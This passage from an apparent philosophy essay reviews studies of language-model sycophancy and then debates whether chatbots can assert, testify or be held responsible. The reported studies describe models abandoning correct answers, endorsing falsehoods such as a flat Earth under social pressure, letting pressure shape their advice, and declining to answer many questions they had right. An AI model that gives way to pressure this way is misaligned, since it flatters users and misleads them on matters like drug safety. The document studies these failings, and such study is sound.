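Errors that remained after one request to try again were very hard to correct without new information. Tran followed the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong, and after nine further requests the model had corrected three. When the user gave it the option of not answering, it declined to answer 94% of these questions, but also 62% of those it had been getting right. When the user stated the correct answer, the model corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing.

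Asking the same questions in a fresh conversation corrected none of the errors. This proves little, because Tran set the model to output the most probable token at every step, so the same question was almost certain to produce the same answer.

Tran also gave four models a sentence from documents about each question, which is closer to what a search tool does. The models corrected 90 of 111 persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, but only 20 of 330 when it didn't. This fits what Huang and colleagues found about outside feedback. On this evidence, the customer asking about verapamil is unlikely to get a better answer by telling the chatbot to check again, but probably will by pasting in the warning from the leaflet.

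The same conversations raise a problem for the standard, which assumes that a model has one degree of belief to update. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer rose by 0.14. When the user supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose and stated confidence fell. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicted strong models' responses to separate questions well, but Tran's results show that several supposed measures of that number can move in different directions once a user replies. Most of Tran's models were small, and most of the analyses were exploratory. The exact pattern didn't carry over to other models, though some disagreement between the measures did.

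### When giving way is reasonable

Changing an answer under pressure is not always a fault. Jittham asked six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or invented. The models changed between 4% and 11% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and between 15% and 34% when the user claimed that the opposite answer was correct.

The user in this experiment contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so the contradictions were no evidence about the reviews. But a model could not detect this from a single conversation. The models were right about 60% of the time on average, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a model assumes that the user judges reviews independently and about as accurately as it does, the user has a 0.4 chance of disagreeing when the model is right and a 0.6 chance when it is wrong. A disagreement therefore lowers the odds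 that the model is right to 1.5 × 0.4/0.6, or 1 to 1. Switching is then no worse than keeping the original answer, so some of what Jittham counts as sycophancy may have been a reasonable response to a second opinion.

The size of the loss of accuracy is also unclear from this study. Jittham reports an average of 6.3 percentage points, but the study's counts of changed answers imply about 13. The wider argument is that agents have more occasions to drift towards the user's view because they go through many rounds of feedback on a job. That seems likely enough, although the experiment used at most two follow-up messages and gave the models no tools.

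### Pressure on things that nearly everyone knows

A model may hold its views about hotel reviews weakly, so claims it should hold firmly are a better test. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five for *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on. For example, someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would have to rethink all counting and measuring. They admit that Madrid is a weaker case, since less depends on it.

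The experimenters tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five separate conversations for each model and claim. The models first rejected the false claim. The experimenters then appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. They never offered evidence against the claim itself. Doubts about all training data might justify some general modesty, but they are no reason to think that the Earth is flat rather than round.

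All sixteen models gave way at least once, either by endorsing the falsehood or by openly suspending judgement. Personal appeals were enough to make the older models give way, typically in three to eight turns. Several newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, rejected those appeals and explained what was wrong with them, but later gave way to the sceptical arguments and to criticism of the way the models themselves argued.

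The experimenters counted a model as having given way if it did so even once, and they report no rates. With five conversations on each of five claims, a model that gave way in only 5% of conversations would have about a 72% chance of doing so at least once, if the conversations were independent. So the result shows that none of these models was immune, but not how often an ordinary user could talk one out of believing in evolution. Newer models may also do better. Sokol and colleagues mention that Anthropic has described training data for its later Claude Opus 4.7 aimed specifically at sycophancy when users push back.

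The models defended 2 + 2 = 4 while they had a rebuttal and withdrew it when they ran out. At that point, none of them kept the claim while conceding that it couldn't answer the argument, as people often do. Someone who can't find the flaw in Zeno's proof that motion is impossible still expects to get across the room, because a flaw somewhere in the proof is much more credible than its conclusion. Wittgenstein thought that some certainties of this kind don't rest on arguments at all, because we use them to test other claims. The models in this experiment instead treated 2 + 2 = 4 as a thesis that they had to defend.

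### Can a user undo the pressure?

Suppose the customer has talked a chatbot into saying that the drugs are safe, and then says, "Sorry, I was wrong, ignore that." A chatbot that revises well would return to its original answer. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this with seven open-weight models, each on the same two sets of 500 multiple-choice questions. The user argued for one wrong answer with growing insistence and then tried to undo the effect. Shnaidman measured the probability the model gave that wrong answer, compared with a conversation without pressure.

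On one of the two sets, the probability Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer rose from 0.09 without pressure to 0.92 with it. The probability was still 0.75 after the user asked the model to ignore the earlier claims and answer from factual knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B recovered far better on the other set, where the probability rose from 0.08 to 0.93 under pressure and fell to 0.11 after the request.

By Shnaidman's criterion, a retraction by the user and a plain request to ignore the earlier claims restored normal behaviour in only 2 of the 14 pairs each. The criterion is strict because it requires five measures to return almost to their starting points, and Qwen2.5-14B failed it with only a small gap remaining. Removing the pressure from the context worked in all 14 pairs, but this was bound to happen because it leaves the model with the same kind of conversation as before. Replacing the argument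 with a neutral summary worked in 11 pairs.

Trusted evidence could also overcome the pressure while the whole argument stayed in the context. Adding it raised accuracy to 92.9%, compared with 36.8% when the model was only asked to ignore the argument. Shnaidman built that evidence from the answer key, so the figure is for a perfect source, and a real search may not match it.

Other work suggests that the problem is worst in small models. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They pressed the model until it adopted a particular false answer, then asked the question again. Llama 3.2 3B got 16 of 46 questions right with the argument still in its context, and 42 of 46 when a neutral exchange replaced the argument. Six much larger hosted models adopted a false answer 87 times in total. When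 Dutta and colleagues asked again, these models gave the right answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a fresh one.

If a product stores notes from earlier conversations, its developers have to decide what to keep from an argument like this. Shnaidman's results suggest that a neutral summary would do less harm than a record of the user's claims, but the experiment didn't include assistants with lasting memory.

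### Evidence and pressure at the same time

Real users often supply evidence and pressure together. A hospital manager may mention a new test result and also make clear which answer would please the board. If the model then changes its view, we can't tell from that alone whether the evidence or the pressure caused the change. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) wrote 36 scenarios to which they could add evidence and pressure separately. In a medical example, the claim is that a patient should receive antibiotics. The evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, while the pressure comes from someone who wants a particular conclusion and offers no relevant fact. Each scenario appears with neither, with each alone, and with both.

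Each model reported its view as a probability, as a choice between supporting the claim, opposing it and being uncertain, and as advice on what to do. For choices and advice, the score is how often the added evidence or pressure moved the response towards the conclusion it favoured, minus how often it moved the response away, so it runs from −1 to 1. Evidence moved choices towards the favoured conclusion more than pressure did. Qwen3-8B scored 0.35 for evidence and 0.12 for pressure, and Llama3.1-8B scored 0.20 and 0.02.

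Qwen's advice followed the opposite pattern, scoring about −0.04 for evidence and 0.18 for pressure. This result is awkward for anyone who thinks that beliefs guide action, because what the model said about the claim responded to evidence, while its advice responded to pressure. The scores deserve limited weight, however, because they changed when Guo and Cui altered the comparison message or the settings for picking tokens, and because both models are small.

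Guo and Cui also tried telling a model to disregard pressure. In a smaller set of 12 scenarios, the probabilities that Gemma3-12B reported then moved about 9 percentage points less in the direction of the pressure. But their total movement in either direction rose by about 7 points, because the model now sometimes moved away from what the manager wanted. Anyone who knew this could steer the model by asking for the opposite of what they wanted, and its answer would still depend on something irrelevant to the patient.

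### The price of firmness

Companies can also train models to stand firm. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured what else this training changes. When a model had answered a question correctly, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and counted how often the model gave way. When it had answered wrongly, they supplied a note with good evidence and counted how often it corrected itself. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave way in 70.5% of cases and corrected itself in 60.7%, averaged over four sets of questions. Qwen3-8B gave way in only 17.1% and corrected itself in 53.7%.

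The extra training used pairs of replies and adjusted the model to favour the better one in each pair. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers under pressure reduced giving way by 32.9 percentage points. It also reduced warranted correction by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the same evidence came as the user's own claim, so the model had become more resistant to good evidence as well as to pressure. On arithmetic problems, training it to accept good evidence raised warranted correction from reference notes by 15.0 points, but also raised giving way by 11.7 points.

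Ma and colleagues found that the components inside the models that drove giving way overlapped considerably with those that drove warranted correction. Steering a model towards one tended to push it towards the other. Both may depend on a general tendency to let the latest message override an earlier answer.

This trade-off does not always occur. On questions about little-known people and things, training for firmness reduced giving way by 41.9 points and improved warranted correction by about 10. Training on both goals at once helped in many cases, but not reliably. Llama-3.1-8B improved on both in three of the four sets of questions, while Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well before this training, did so in only one.

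This complicates the idea that a company can make a lasting correction by changing a model's weights. Users complained that GPT-4o agreed too much, and training can reduce that. But if the company tests only whether the new model keeps its answers when users disagree, it may end up with a model that also keeps its answer when the customer pastes in the warning about verapamil.

### Writing the answer's support down first

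Part of the problem may be that a model judges its own work after reading the complaint. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) found a clear sign of this in code-reviewing agents. A bare complaint lowered their confidence by roughly the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. If an agent forms its estimate after reading the complaint and then adjusts the estimate for the complaint, it counts the same objection twice, so its confidence can fall from 0.8 to 0.31 instead of 0.57.

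Bui's remedy, which requires no retraining, adapts Annie Duke's advice that decision-makers write down what they believe, why, and how sure they are before they learn how things turned out. Before reading the user's reply, the agent privately lists the main claims in its work, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a note of what supports it, such as a test that the code passed. When the reply arrives, the agent works out which claims it concerns and leaves the others alone. If its confidence in a claim is at least 0.5, it responds to a vague complaint by keeping the claim and asking what went wrong, and to a specific complaint by checking the claim and changing it only if the check finds an error. If its confidence is below 0.5, it fixes a specific problem and asks about a vague one.

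In one test, five of Google's Gemini models each had 15 sound reports and calculations that a user wrongly criticised, and 5 flawed ones that a user rightly corrected. The models spoiled 54.7% of the sound drafts when they wrote no list, 12.0% when they wrote one before reading the criticism, and 45.3% when they wrote the same list afterwards. With the early list, the share of flawed drafts they repaired fell from 96% to 92%, a difference of one draft in 25. The method therefore didn't greatly reduce repairs in this test, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest reduction.

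Instructing a model to be stubborn worked less well. Bui tested instructions of several strengths on hard exam questions, where half of the user's hints were wrong and half were right. Stronger instructions led the models to reject more of the wrong hints, but also more of the right ones. An agent that has a separate confidence for each claim can keep the step it has tested and give up the one it guessed.

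The list is only as good as the checks behind it. When models without tools were asked for supporting evidence, they often gave filler such as "checked manually". On financial questions, the weaker models sometimes recorded a wrong initial calculation and kept it when the user offered a helpful hint. The benefit also depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the five, spoiled 14 of its 15 sound drafts without the list and one with it. Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest, spoiled none without the list and one with it, and its final accuracy on the exam questions fell from 68.1% to 63.8%. Bui works at Google and tested only Google's models, using simulated users whose mistaken complaints were mostly brief, so other researchers need to repeat the work with real users.

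### Does giving way show that there was no belief?

One of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* is that it stays relatively stable unless new evidence turns up. A model that abandons the claim that the Earth is round after an appeal to friendship fails this condition, at least for that claim in that conversation. It seems natural to conclude that the model never believed the Earth was round and had only been producing the usual sentence.

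But people also give way without evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. This doesn't show that they had no beliefs about the lines, and many told Asch that they had known the group was wrong but hadn't wanted to stand out. Sokol and colleagues predict that people who faced their script would more often keep the claim and concede the argument. They may well be right, but they didn't test any people.

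The parallel with Asch works best if a model's words can change while its view stays the same. There is some evidence of that in Dutta and colleagues' larger models, which mostly gave the right answer as soon as someone asked again. The parallel fits the small Llama model less well, because the argument kept affecting its answers.

Anyone who defends the idea that models have stable beliefs by treating their concessions as politeness has to treat many of their admissions of error as politeness too. If a model can agree that the drugs are safe without changing its view, it can agree that they are dangerous in the same way. A customer who gets the chatbot to admit an error then can't tell whether anything has changed apart from the wording.

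Perfect stability would be no better as a sign of belief. A conversation cannot change what a model's fixed weights store about verapamil, but it cannot change a misprint in a leaflet either, and a leaflet has no beliefs.

Instability therefore counts against belief only to the extent that it is indiscriminate. If a model drops right and wrong answers alike whenever someone expresses doubt, as Qwen2.5-7B came close to doing, an interpretationist has little reason to say it holds beliefs. A model that resists empty objections, changes its answer when given good evidence, and occasionally gives in to long and clever persuasion is much more like a person.

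A better test would be to check what a model does after it concedes. An experimenter could press it into agreeing that the two drugs are safe together, then ask it for a treatment plan or offer it a bet. If the plan still kept the drugs apart, the model would have conceded only in words, but if it combined them, pressure alone would have changed whatever was guiding the model's behaviour. Sokol and colleagues observed something like the second outcome when GPT-4o, having accepted that the Earth is flat, then described horizons as edges and a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. They point out that a model would write the same thing if it was only playing along.

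## Can a language model be held to account for what it says?

A chatbot that called verapamil and Paxlovid safe together may later admit the error, but a customer who ended up in hospital may want more than that. If the pharmacist had given the same advice, the customer could demand her reasons, blame her if they were poor, and claim compensation. Someone can be answerable in one of these ways but not the others.

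A speaker is answerable for a claim if others can properly demand reasons for it. She is accountable if others can properly blame or sanction her for it, or require her to put things right. She is liable if the law makes her compensate or pay. Suppose the pharmacist carefully followed software that later turned out to be faulty. She is answerable, because the customer may ask why she said yes, but she has a good excuse, so blaming her would be unfair. Her employer might still be liable, since a legal duty to pay can exist without moral fault. If a six-year-old mistakenly says the stove is off and a fire starts, she can often explain why she thought it was off, but nobody would expect her to pay for the damage.

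Philosophers often use "responsible" for all three, and an argument about machines can look stronger than it is if the word changes meaning halfway through.

### Harm with nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. One of his examples, which Löhr discusses in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can point out that the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory, so nobody at the company could predict or control what it did. People normally accept that as an excuse, and it makes no sense to blame the lift, so nobody seems fairly responsible for the loss. Matthias adds that the manufacturer might still be at fault for selling such lifts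 without a proper warning.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about weapons that choose their own targets. If one kills soldiers who are trying to surrender, its programmers and the commanding officer may both truthfully say they couldn't have foreseen it. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because punishment involves suffering.

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, doubt that these gaps are real. They think many such cases are either accidents, for which we shouldn't expect to find a culprit, or the result of somebody's carelessness. The human driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 later pleaded guilty to endangerment, though many philosophers had taken the case as a clear example of a responsibility gap.

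P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) helps to explain why it matters whether there is anyone to blame. Strawson thought holding people responsible rests on attitudes such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, which are our responses to the good or ill will people show us. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person. We also set resentment aside with those who can't take a full part in ordinary relationships, such as very small children, and try to manage or teach them instead.

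Most people treat dogs this way too, although some owners insist that a dog looks guilty when it has misbehaved. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, cites experiments in which dogs gave the same look when they had done nothing wrong but expected a scolding. Chatbots that apologise to anyone with a grievance may likewise be reacting to the complaint rather than recognising that they did something wrong. Users get angry with chatbots, but on Strawson's view the anger is fitting only if a chatbot can show them ill will or disregard.

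### How speakers keep score

The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that part of asserting a claim is taking on a commitment to defend it with reasons if someone challenges it. Other people keep track of the speaker's commitments and of which ones she is entitled to, meaning that she has adequate grounds for them, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping. He also thinks that a claim gets its meaning from what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper is committed to the claim that it conducts electricity, and can't consistently add that it is made of aluminium.

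When the pharmacist says yes, the customer adds to her score a commitment to the claim that the two drugs are safe together. Other commitments come with it, such as that the customer needs no special warning. Her answer also rules out the claim that Paxlovid makes verapamil build up to dangerous levels. The customer assumes the pharmacist is entitled to these commitments, because pharmacists usually have grounds for what they say about medicines. The customer also gains the right to repeat the claim at home and to refer anyone who doubts it to the pharmacist.

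A doctor who overhears the conversation and knows about the drug interaction keeps a different score. He attributes the same commitment to the pharmacist but not the entitlement. When the customer comes back dizzy and complains, the pharmacist has to give grounds for her claim or withdraw it. If she withdraws it, the customer can no longer repeat it on her authority.

Her actions also count. If she would never let her own father take the two drugs together, others could reasonably suspect that she didn't mean what she said. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but doesn't try to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has produced the sentence without understanding what it commits her to.

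A user can keep a record of what a chatbot says, and might notice that it called the same drugs safe on Monday and dangerous on Tuesday. But scorekeeping, as Brandom describes it, also requires the speaker and the listener to recognise each other as someone who can make claims and criticise them.

### Can a machine testify?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, combine Brandom's account with the older debate about responsibility gaps. Their argument runs:

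1. Asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. Without testimony, an output gives people a reason for belief only if a person accepts responsibility for it.
5. So a chatbot's answer can justify a belief only if somebody vouches for it.

The gap appears when nobody can properly vouch for what a machine says. A company can't check every answer its chatbot will give, so it would be rash to stand behind them all. It would also be unjust to hold people to claims they never made and couldn't have defended. Sparrow and Flenady think this problem has gone largely unnoticed because somebody has already vouched for nearly every machine people rely on.

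The argument works only if "responsible" means the same thing in its first two steps. Brandom's account supports the claim that speakers are answerable, meaning that they owe reasons for what they assert. But Sparrow and Flenady's case against machines is about remorse and punishment, which belong to accountability. They would reply that answerability and accountability go together, because people who make bad claims face criticism, lose their place in later discussions and, for professional malpractice, receive formal punishment.

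That is true of pharmacists, but not of everyone who can tell you something. If a six-year-old says that the stove is on and adds that she saw the flame, her parents learn from her that it is on, even though they wouldn't hold her to adult standards of blame. Assertion therefore seems to require some answerability but much less accountability. If so, showing that a model can't feel remorse doesn't settle whether it can assert things.

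A language model may still not be answerable for what it says. Asking for reasons is useful only if the reply is connected to the speaker's actual grounds. In experiments, Freedman and Toni, and Zhou and colleagues, found that this connection is often weak in language models, though not absent. Models also tend to withdraw correct claims too easily. Current models seem answerable to a limited degree, and more so when they can cite a source the user can check.

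Sparrow and Flenady base their claim that machines can't be responsible mainly on wide agreement among philosophers. Their own explanation, which comes from Wittgenstein, is that we use a person's face and tone of voice to distinguish remorse from mere irritation at the consequences. Nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse, so it's unclear what it would mean to say that it did. We also judge remorse from letters, but we know that the people who wrote them have faces and voices. Sparrow and Flenady accept that their explanation is controversial, and say that any other reason for denying responsibility to machines would serve their argument just as well.

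Another objection is that if being a responsible speaker depends on recognition by other speakers, as Brandom's theory holds, perhaps a community could extend that recognition to chatbots. Sparrow and Flenady stress that the recognition must be mutual, so a speaker must accept other people's right to criticise her claims. A chatbot that gives in to every criticism accepts that right only superficially, because it doesn't distinguish good criticisms from bad ones.

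### Evidence without anyone's word

The step from "not testimony" to "no reason for belief unless somebody accepts responsibility" is the most doubtful part of the argument. A thermometer's reading is a good reason to believe that the room is at 22°C, even though the thermometer asserts nothing. Brandom discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. He accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as an engineer can infer something about the light from a photocell. But he thinks the listener can't treat the parrot as having made a claim.

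A chatbot's answers can be evidence in the same way. Suppose a clinic asks a chatbot about 100 pairs of drugs, 80 of which are safe to combine. The chatbot says "safe" for 76 of the 80 safe pairs and 2 of the 20 dangerous ones. When it says "safe", the probability that the pair is safe rises from 80% to 76/78, or about 97%. The calculation is the same whether or not the chatbot has asserted anything or anyone has vouched for it.

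Sparrow and Flenady could accept these figures. They say that someone who observes a machine for long enough may conclude that its outputs track the facts, and is then responsible for relying on it. But that person is responsible for their own belief, not for the machine's outputs. The chatbot's answers were correlated with the facts before anyone noticed, so Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they call outputs that nobody vouches for "evidentially worthless".

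Without testimony, people can't pass a challenge on to the speaker. A customer who relied on a pharmacist can send doubters to her, but someone who relied on a thermometer has to defend the choice of thermometer. Sparrow and Flenady make the related point that when people who vouch for a machine are challenged, "the machine said so" may excuse them but doesn't justify their claim.

This loss matters more with chatbots than with thermometers. A thermometer measures one thing, and its owner can check it against another thermometer. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and a good record on common drugs is little evidence that it will be right about rare ones. Most customers haven't tested the chatbot and don't know its accuracy figures, so they need someone who has tested it and will defend its answers. The testimony gap is better understood as a shortage of such people than as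 a lack of evidence.

Sparrow and Flenady think a community can decide who is qualified to vouch for a machine. That person needn't be able to explain everything inside it. Sound judgement and a long record of observing the machine may be enough. The community can always withdraw its approval later, as judges can overturn earlier decisions, so Sparrow and Flenady think people can cover the gap but not close it. A program's reliability may not justify every use of it. If police use its outputs to justify arrests in a minority community with a long history of excessive policing, they have to defend that use as well as the program's accuracy.

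### Does the chatbot speak for the company?

If chatbots can't make assertions of their own, perhaps they make them for somebody else. Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that people or companies are ultimately responsible for what machines say, if anyone is. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel proposed in 2022 that such systems perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them, which would make a chatbot a proxy, rather like a spokesperson.

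Löhr accepts this account for simple transactions. If you ask Amazon's Alexa to order chocolate and receive socks, Amazon, rather than Alexa, owes you an apology and the chocolate, because nobody has made a contract with Alexa.

The proxy account fits a chatbot that reports a shop's returns policy, but it is much less convincing for open-ended answers such as improvised medical advice. A spokesperson usually reads out a statement that the company has approved, or knows its position well enough to speak for it. But nobody at the company knew that a customer would ask the chatbot about verapamil and Paxlovid, and the company may have had no view about them.

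Löhr has a different objection, based on an imaginary Alexa 2.0 that takes a year to adapt to its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, and Amazon had warned in the manual that the assistant would make mistakes while it learned. Löhr concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for this failure, but would be if the mistakes continued after the learning period.

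If you promise a neighbour that you'll mow her lawn, you owe it to her in particular, and she can complain in a way that a stranger can't. By contrast, a whole community can blame a reckless driver. Löhr thinks ordinary statements work similarly to promises, because a speaker owes it to the listener that what she says is true. When Alexa 2.0 agrees to turn on the oven and doesn't, its owner seems to have this kind of personal complaint but nobody to address it to. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. He thinks we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or conclude that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do.

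The lift example depends on a product that changes itself after it is sold. Most current chatbots have fixed weights, so their makers, unlike the lift's manufacturer, can't say that the machine rewrote itself. These makers still can't predict every answer, but Amazon would have chosen to sell an assistant that makes mistakes, and to have it say "Ok, sure!" instead of "I'm still learning, so please check the oven". Amazon may be answerable for that choice even if nobody there is to blame for the cold dinner.

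The alternative that Löhr rejects also seems easier to accept than he suggests. People say that a printer "says" the ink is low without thinking it has given its word. They could talk about chatbots in the same loose way and expect any apologies to come from people.

### Does a chatbot cooperate with its users?

The printer example comes from Almotahari's *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), which argues that language models can't make assertions because they aren't cooperative speakers. Almotahari is replying to Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who compare two identical announcements over an airport loudspeaker, one made by an employee and the other produced by a computer. Passengers learn the same thing in what seems to be the same way, so Freiman and Miller see no reason to call only the employee's announcement an assertion.

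Almotahari thinks passengers gain knowledge from the two in different ways. He starts from Paul Grice's theory that conversation is a joint activity in which people try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. To take part properly, a speaker needs what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. He reserves the word "assertion" for speech that can pass on knowledge through this cooperation.

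Almotahari argues that chatbots have no discursive respect for their users. In a joint activity, someone who benefits from another person's respect without returning it is taking advantage of them. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them some in return. But users don't seem to owe them any. If you walk away while a person is in the middle of a sentence, you owe them an explanation or an apology, whereas you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering.

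This inference seems weak, because users may owe chatbots nothing for another reason, which is that closing the tab does the chatbot no harm. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe discursive respect only to those who can suffer from its absence, for example by being made to feel small. A chatbot might reliably adapt its answers to what a user is trying to find out and still be unable to suffer in this way.

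Almotahari replies to this kind of objection that a disposition isn't the same attitude if it creates no obligation to reciprocate. That may be right about respect, but it's less clear that it matters for knowledge. A customer learns about a drug interaction because the pharmacist is careful to get it right. Whether the customer could hurt the pharmacist's feelings seems irrelevant.

Even if Almotahari is right, chatbots could still be useful sources. He compares them to reliable clocks, which indicate the time without informing anyone of it, and suggests that animal signals may be an even better comparison. He disputes how people learn from chatbots, but doesn't deny that they can.

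Monti (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, drawing on Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, a speaker implicitly claims that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it, and that she is sincere. The pharmacist can defend all three claims by citing the evidence, her professional role and the way she treats her own family. Monti thinks a chatbot can't, because it has no experience of the world, no place in society as an equal, and no inner life. Tools that show an answer's sources would help, but in his view they wouldn't give the chatbot any of these things.

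His point about truth seems the weakest, because a chatbot connected to a drug database can show the user the entry. Sincerity is a harder problem, because it requires the model to have a view of its own that its words may or may not match.

### Could a model have commitments of its own?

Miller (2023) argues in *Holding Large Language Models to Account* that if language models can make real contributions to science, then they can genuinely use language, be systematically wrong, and be responsible for their errors. By contrast, Sambrotta (2023) argues in *If God Looked Into AIs* that today's models can't appreciate reward or punishment, so we can't hold them responsible, and therefore they aren't genuine language users.

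Someone who accepts the connection therefore still has to decide which side to start from. Miller's argument requires a kind of contribution that only a language user could make, since a telescope also contributes to science. Sambrotta's argument requires a capacity to suffer or enjoy things, which is a much stronger requirement than owing reasons for a claim.

Fleig-Goldstein wants to test whether a model can be held accountable without first finding out what it believes or feels. He argues that an accountable agent must be committed to the relevant norms, such as honesty or the rules of the road, and that this commitment shows in how the agent copes when its situation changes. The underlying capacity, which he calls meta-reflection, is the ability to keep doing as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when those resources change.

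For example, one vegan eats meat when she is very hungry, and another still refuses. Both have a commitment, but hunger reveals a limit to the first vegan's. Fleig-Goldstein counts one commitment as stronger than another only if everything that would break the stronger one would also break the weaker one, and something else would break only the weaker one. If one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social embarrassment, neither is more committed by this standard.

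A misleading message can test a language model in a similar way. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if the user insisted, while GPT-4 still answered 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as evidence of a genuine but limited commitment to rational norms. In an experiment by Sokol and colleagues, newer models resisted personal appeals but gave way to sceptical arguments, which suggests where such limits lie. An image generator fails in a worse way when someone asks for a room with no elephant and it draws an elephant, apologises, and draws another.

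Fleig-Goldstein then sorts failures by cause. A driver who misses a new speed limit because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. If he misses it because he is upset about work, he deserves a ticket but keeps his licence. If he repeatedly drives drunk, he should lose his licence. How he should be treated depends mainly on whether he is able to improve and could reasonably be expected to.

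We can sort the pharmacist's mistakes in the same way. She is not to blame if her software was faulty. If she answered carelessly from memory, she is blameworthy but forgivable, and if she did so again after several warnings, she may be unfit to practise. People have not agreed where to draw these lines for language models. Being right 99% of the time would be unacceptable for a pocket calculator but may be acceptable for some uses of a chatbot. Models also fail in unfamiliar ways, such as losing track of information in the middle of a long document, so people will need new standards for which failures to tolerate.

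The test is very permissive about commitment. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster that orders more bread when it runs out is weakly committed to making toast, and that even a stream flowing around obstacles might pass in a minimal sense. He doesn't think toasters are responsible agents, because accountability requires much stronger commitments, and those commitments must be to norms. But a machine could pursue a norm very persistently and still be only a well-made tool, so a critic can ask whether stronger commitment is what the toaster lacks.

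Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that moral responsibility requires an agent to have commitments that it regards as its own, and that this requires thoughts that mean something to the agent, not only to those who interpret it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken, because the number means something only to its users. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's outputs. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, but according to Keshet, it can't reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

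He also argues that picking tokens at random isn't making a choice. That is correct, but it doesn't establish much, because a developer can remove the randomness by setting the model to pick the most probable token every time, and the question of whether the model has commitments remains. He repeats the redescription fallacy when he appeals to the statistical patterns that models learn in training.

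His claim about promises is more interesting because researchers could test part of it. They could show a model both of its statements, ask it to resolve the conflict, and see whether it stuck to its answer in later decisions. If it did, Fleig-Goldstein would count that as evidence of a commitment. Keshet probably wouldn't, because he denies that the right inputs and outputs are enough to show that a model's states mean anything to it.

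Keshet doesn't say what observation would show that a future model had acquired commitments of its own. Fleig-Goldstein does propose observations that researchers could make, but these may measure a model's dependability more than the ill will or disregard that people resent. His test is therefore more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model for a particular job than whether to blame it.

### What could a sanction achieve?

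Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, say a speaker can be sanctioned for false assertions only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They think chatbots fail the last condition because chatbots have no interests and so nothing can be bad for them.

Sambrotta sees training as a partial counterpart to praise and blame. People use praise and blame to influence what others do next, and developers train models to stop producing certain outputs. But training can change a network without anything being bad for it. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in 2024 that people often lack full control and understanding of what they do, so lacking these can't be what sets machines apart. Like Sambrotta, they emphasise vulnerability, and they see a more serious gap in how unequally vulnerable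 people and AI systems are. A pharmacist's error can harm a customer, and the customer's complaint can get the pharmacist fired. A chatbot's error can also harm the customer, but the chatbot has nothing to lose from a complaint.

Running many instances of a model at once creates a further problem. When a regulator suspends a pharmacist, the penalty falls on the same person who made the mistake and might repeat it. With a language model, these roles can belong to different instances. Suppose a customer persuades one instance that the two drugs are dangerous together, then ends the conversation as a punishment. This removes the only instance that has the correction in its context and leaves all the others unchanged.

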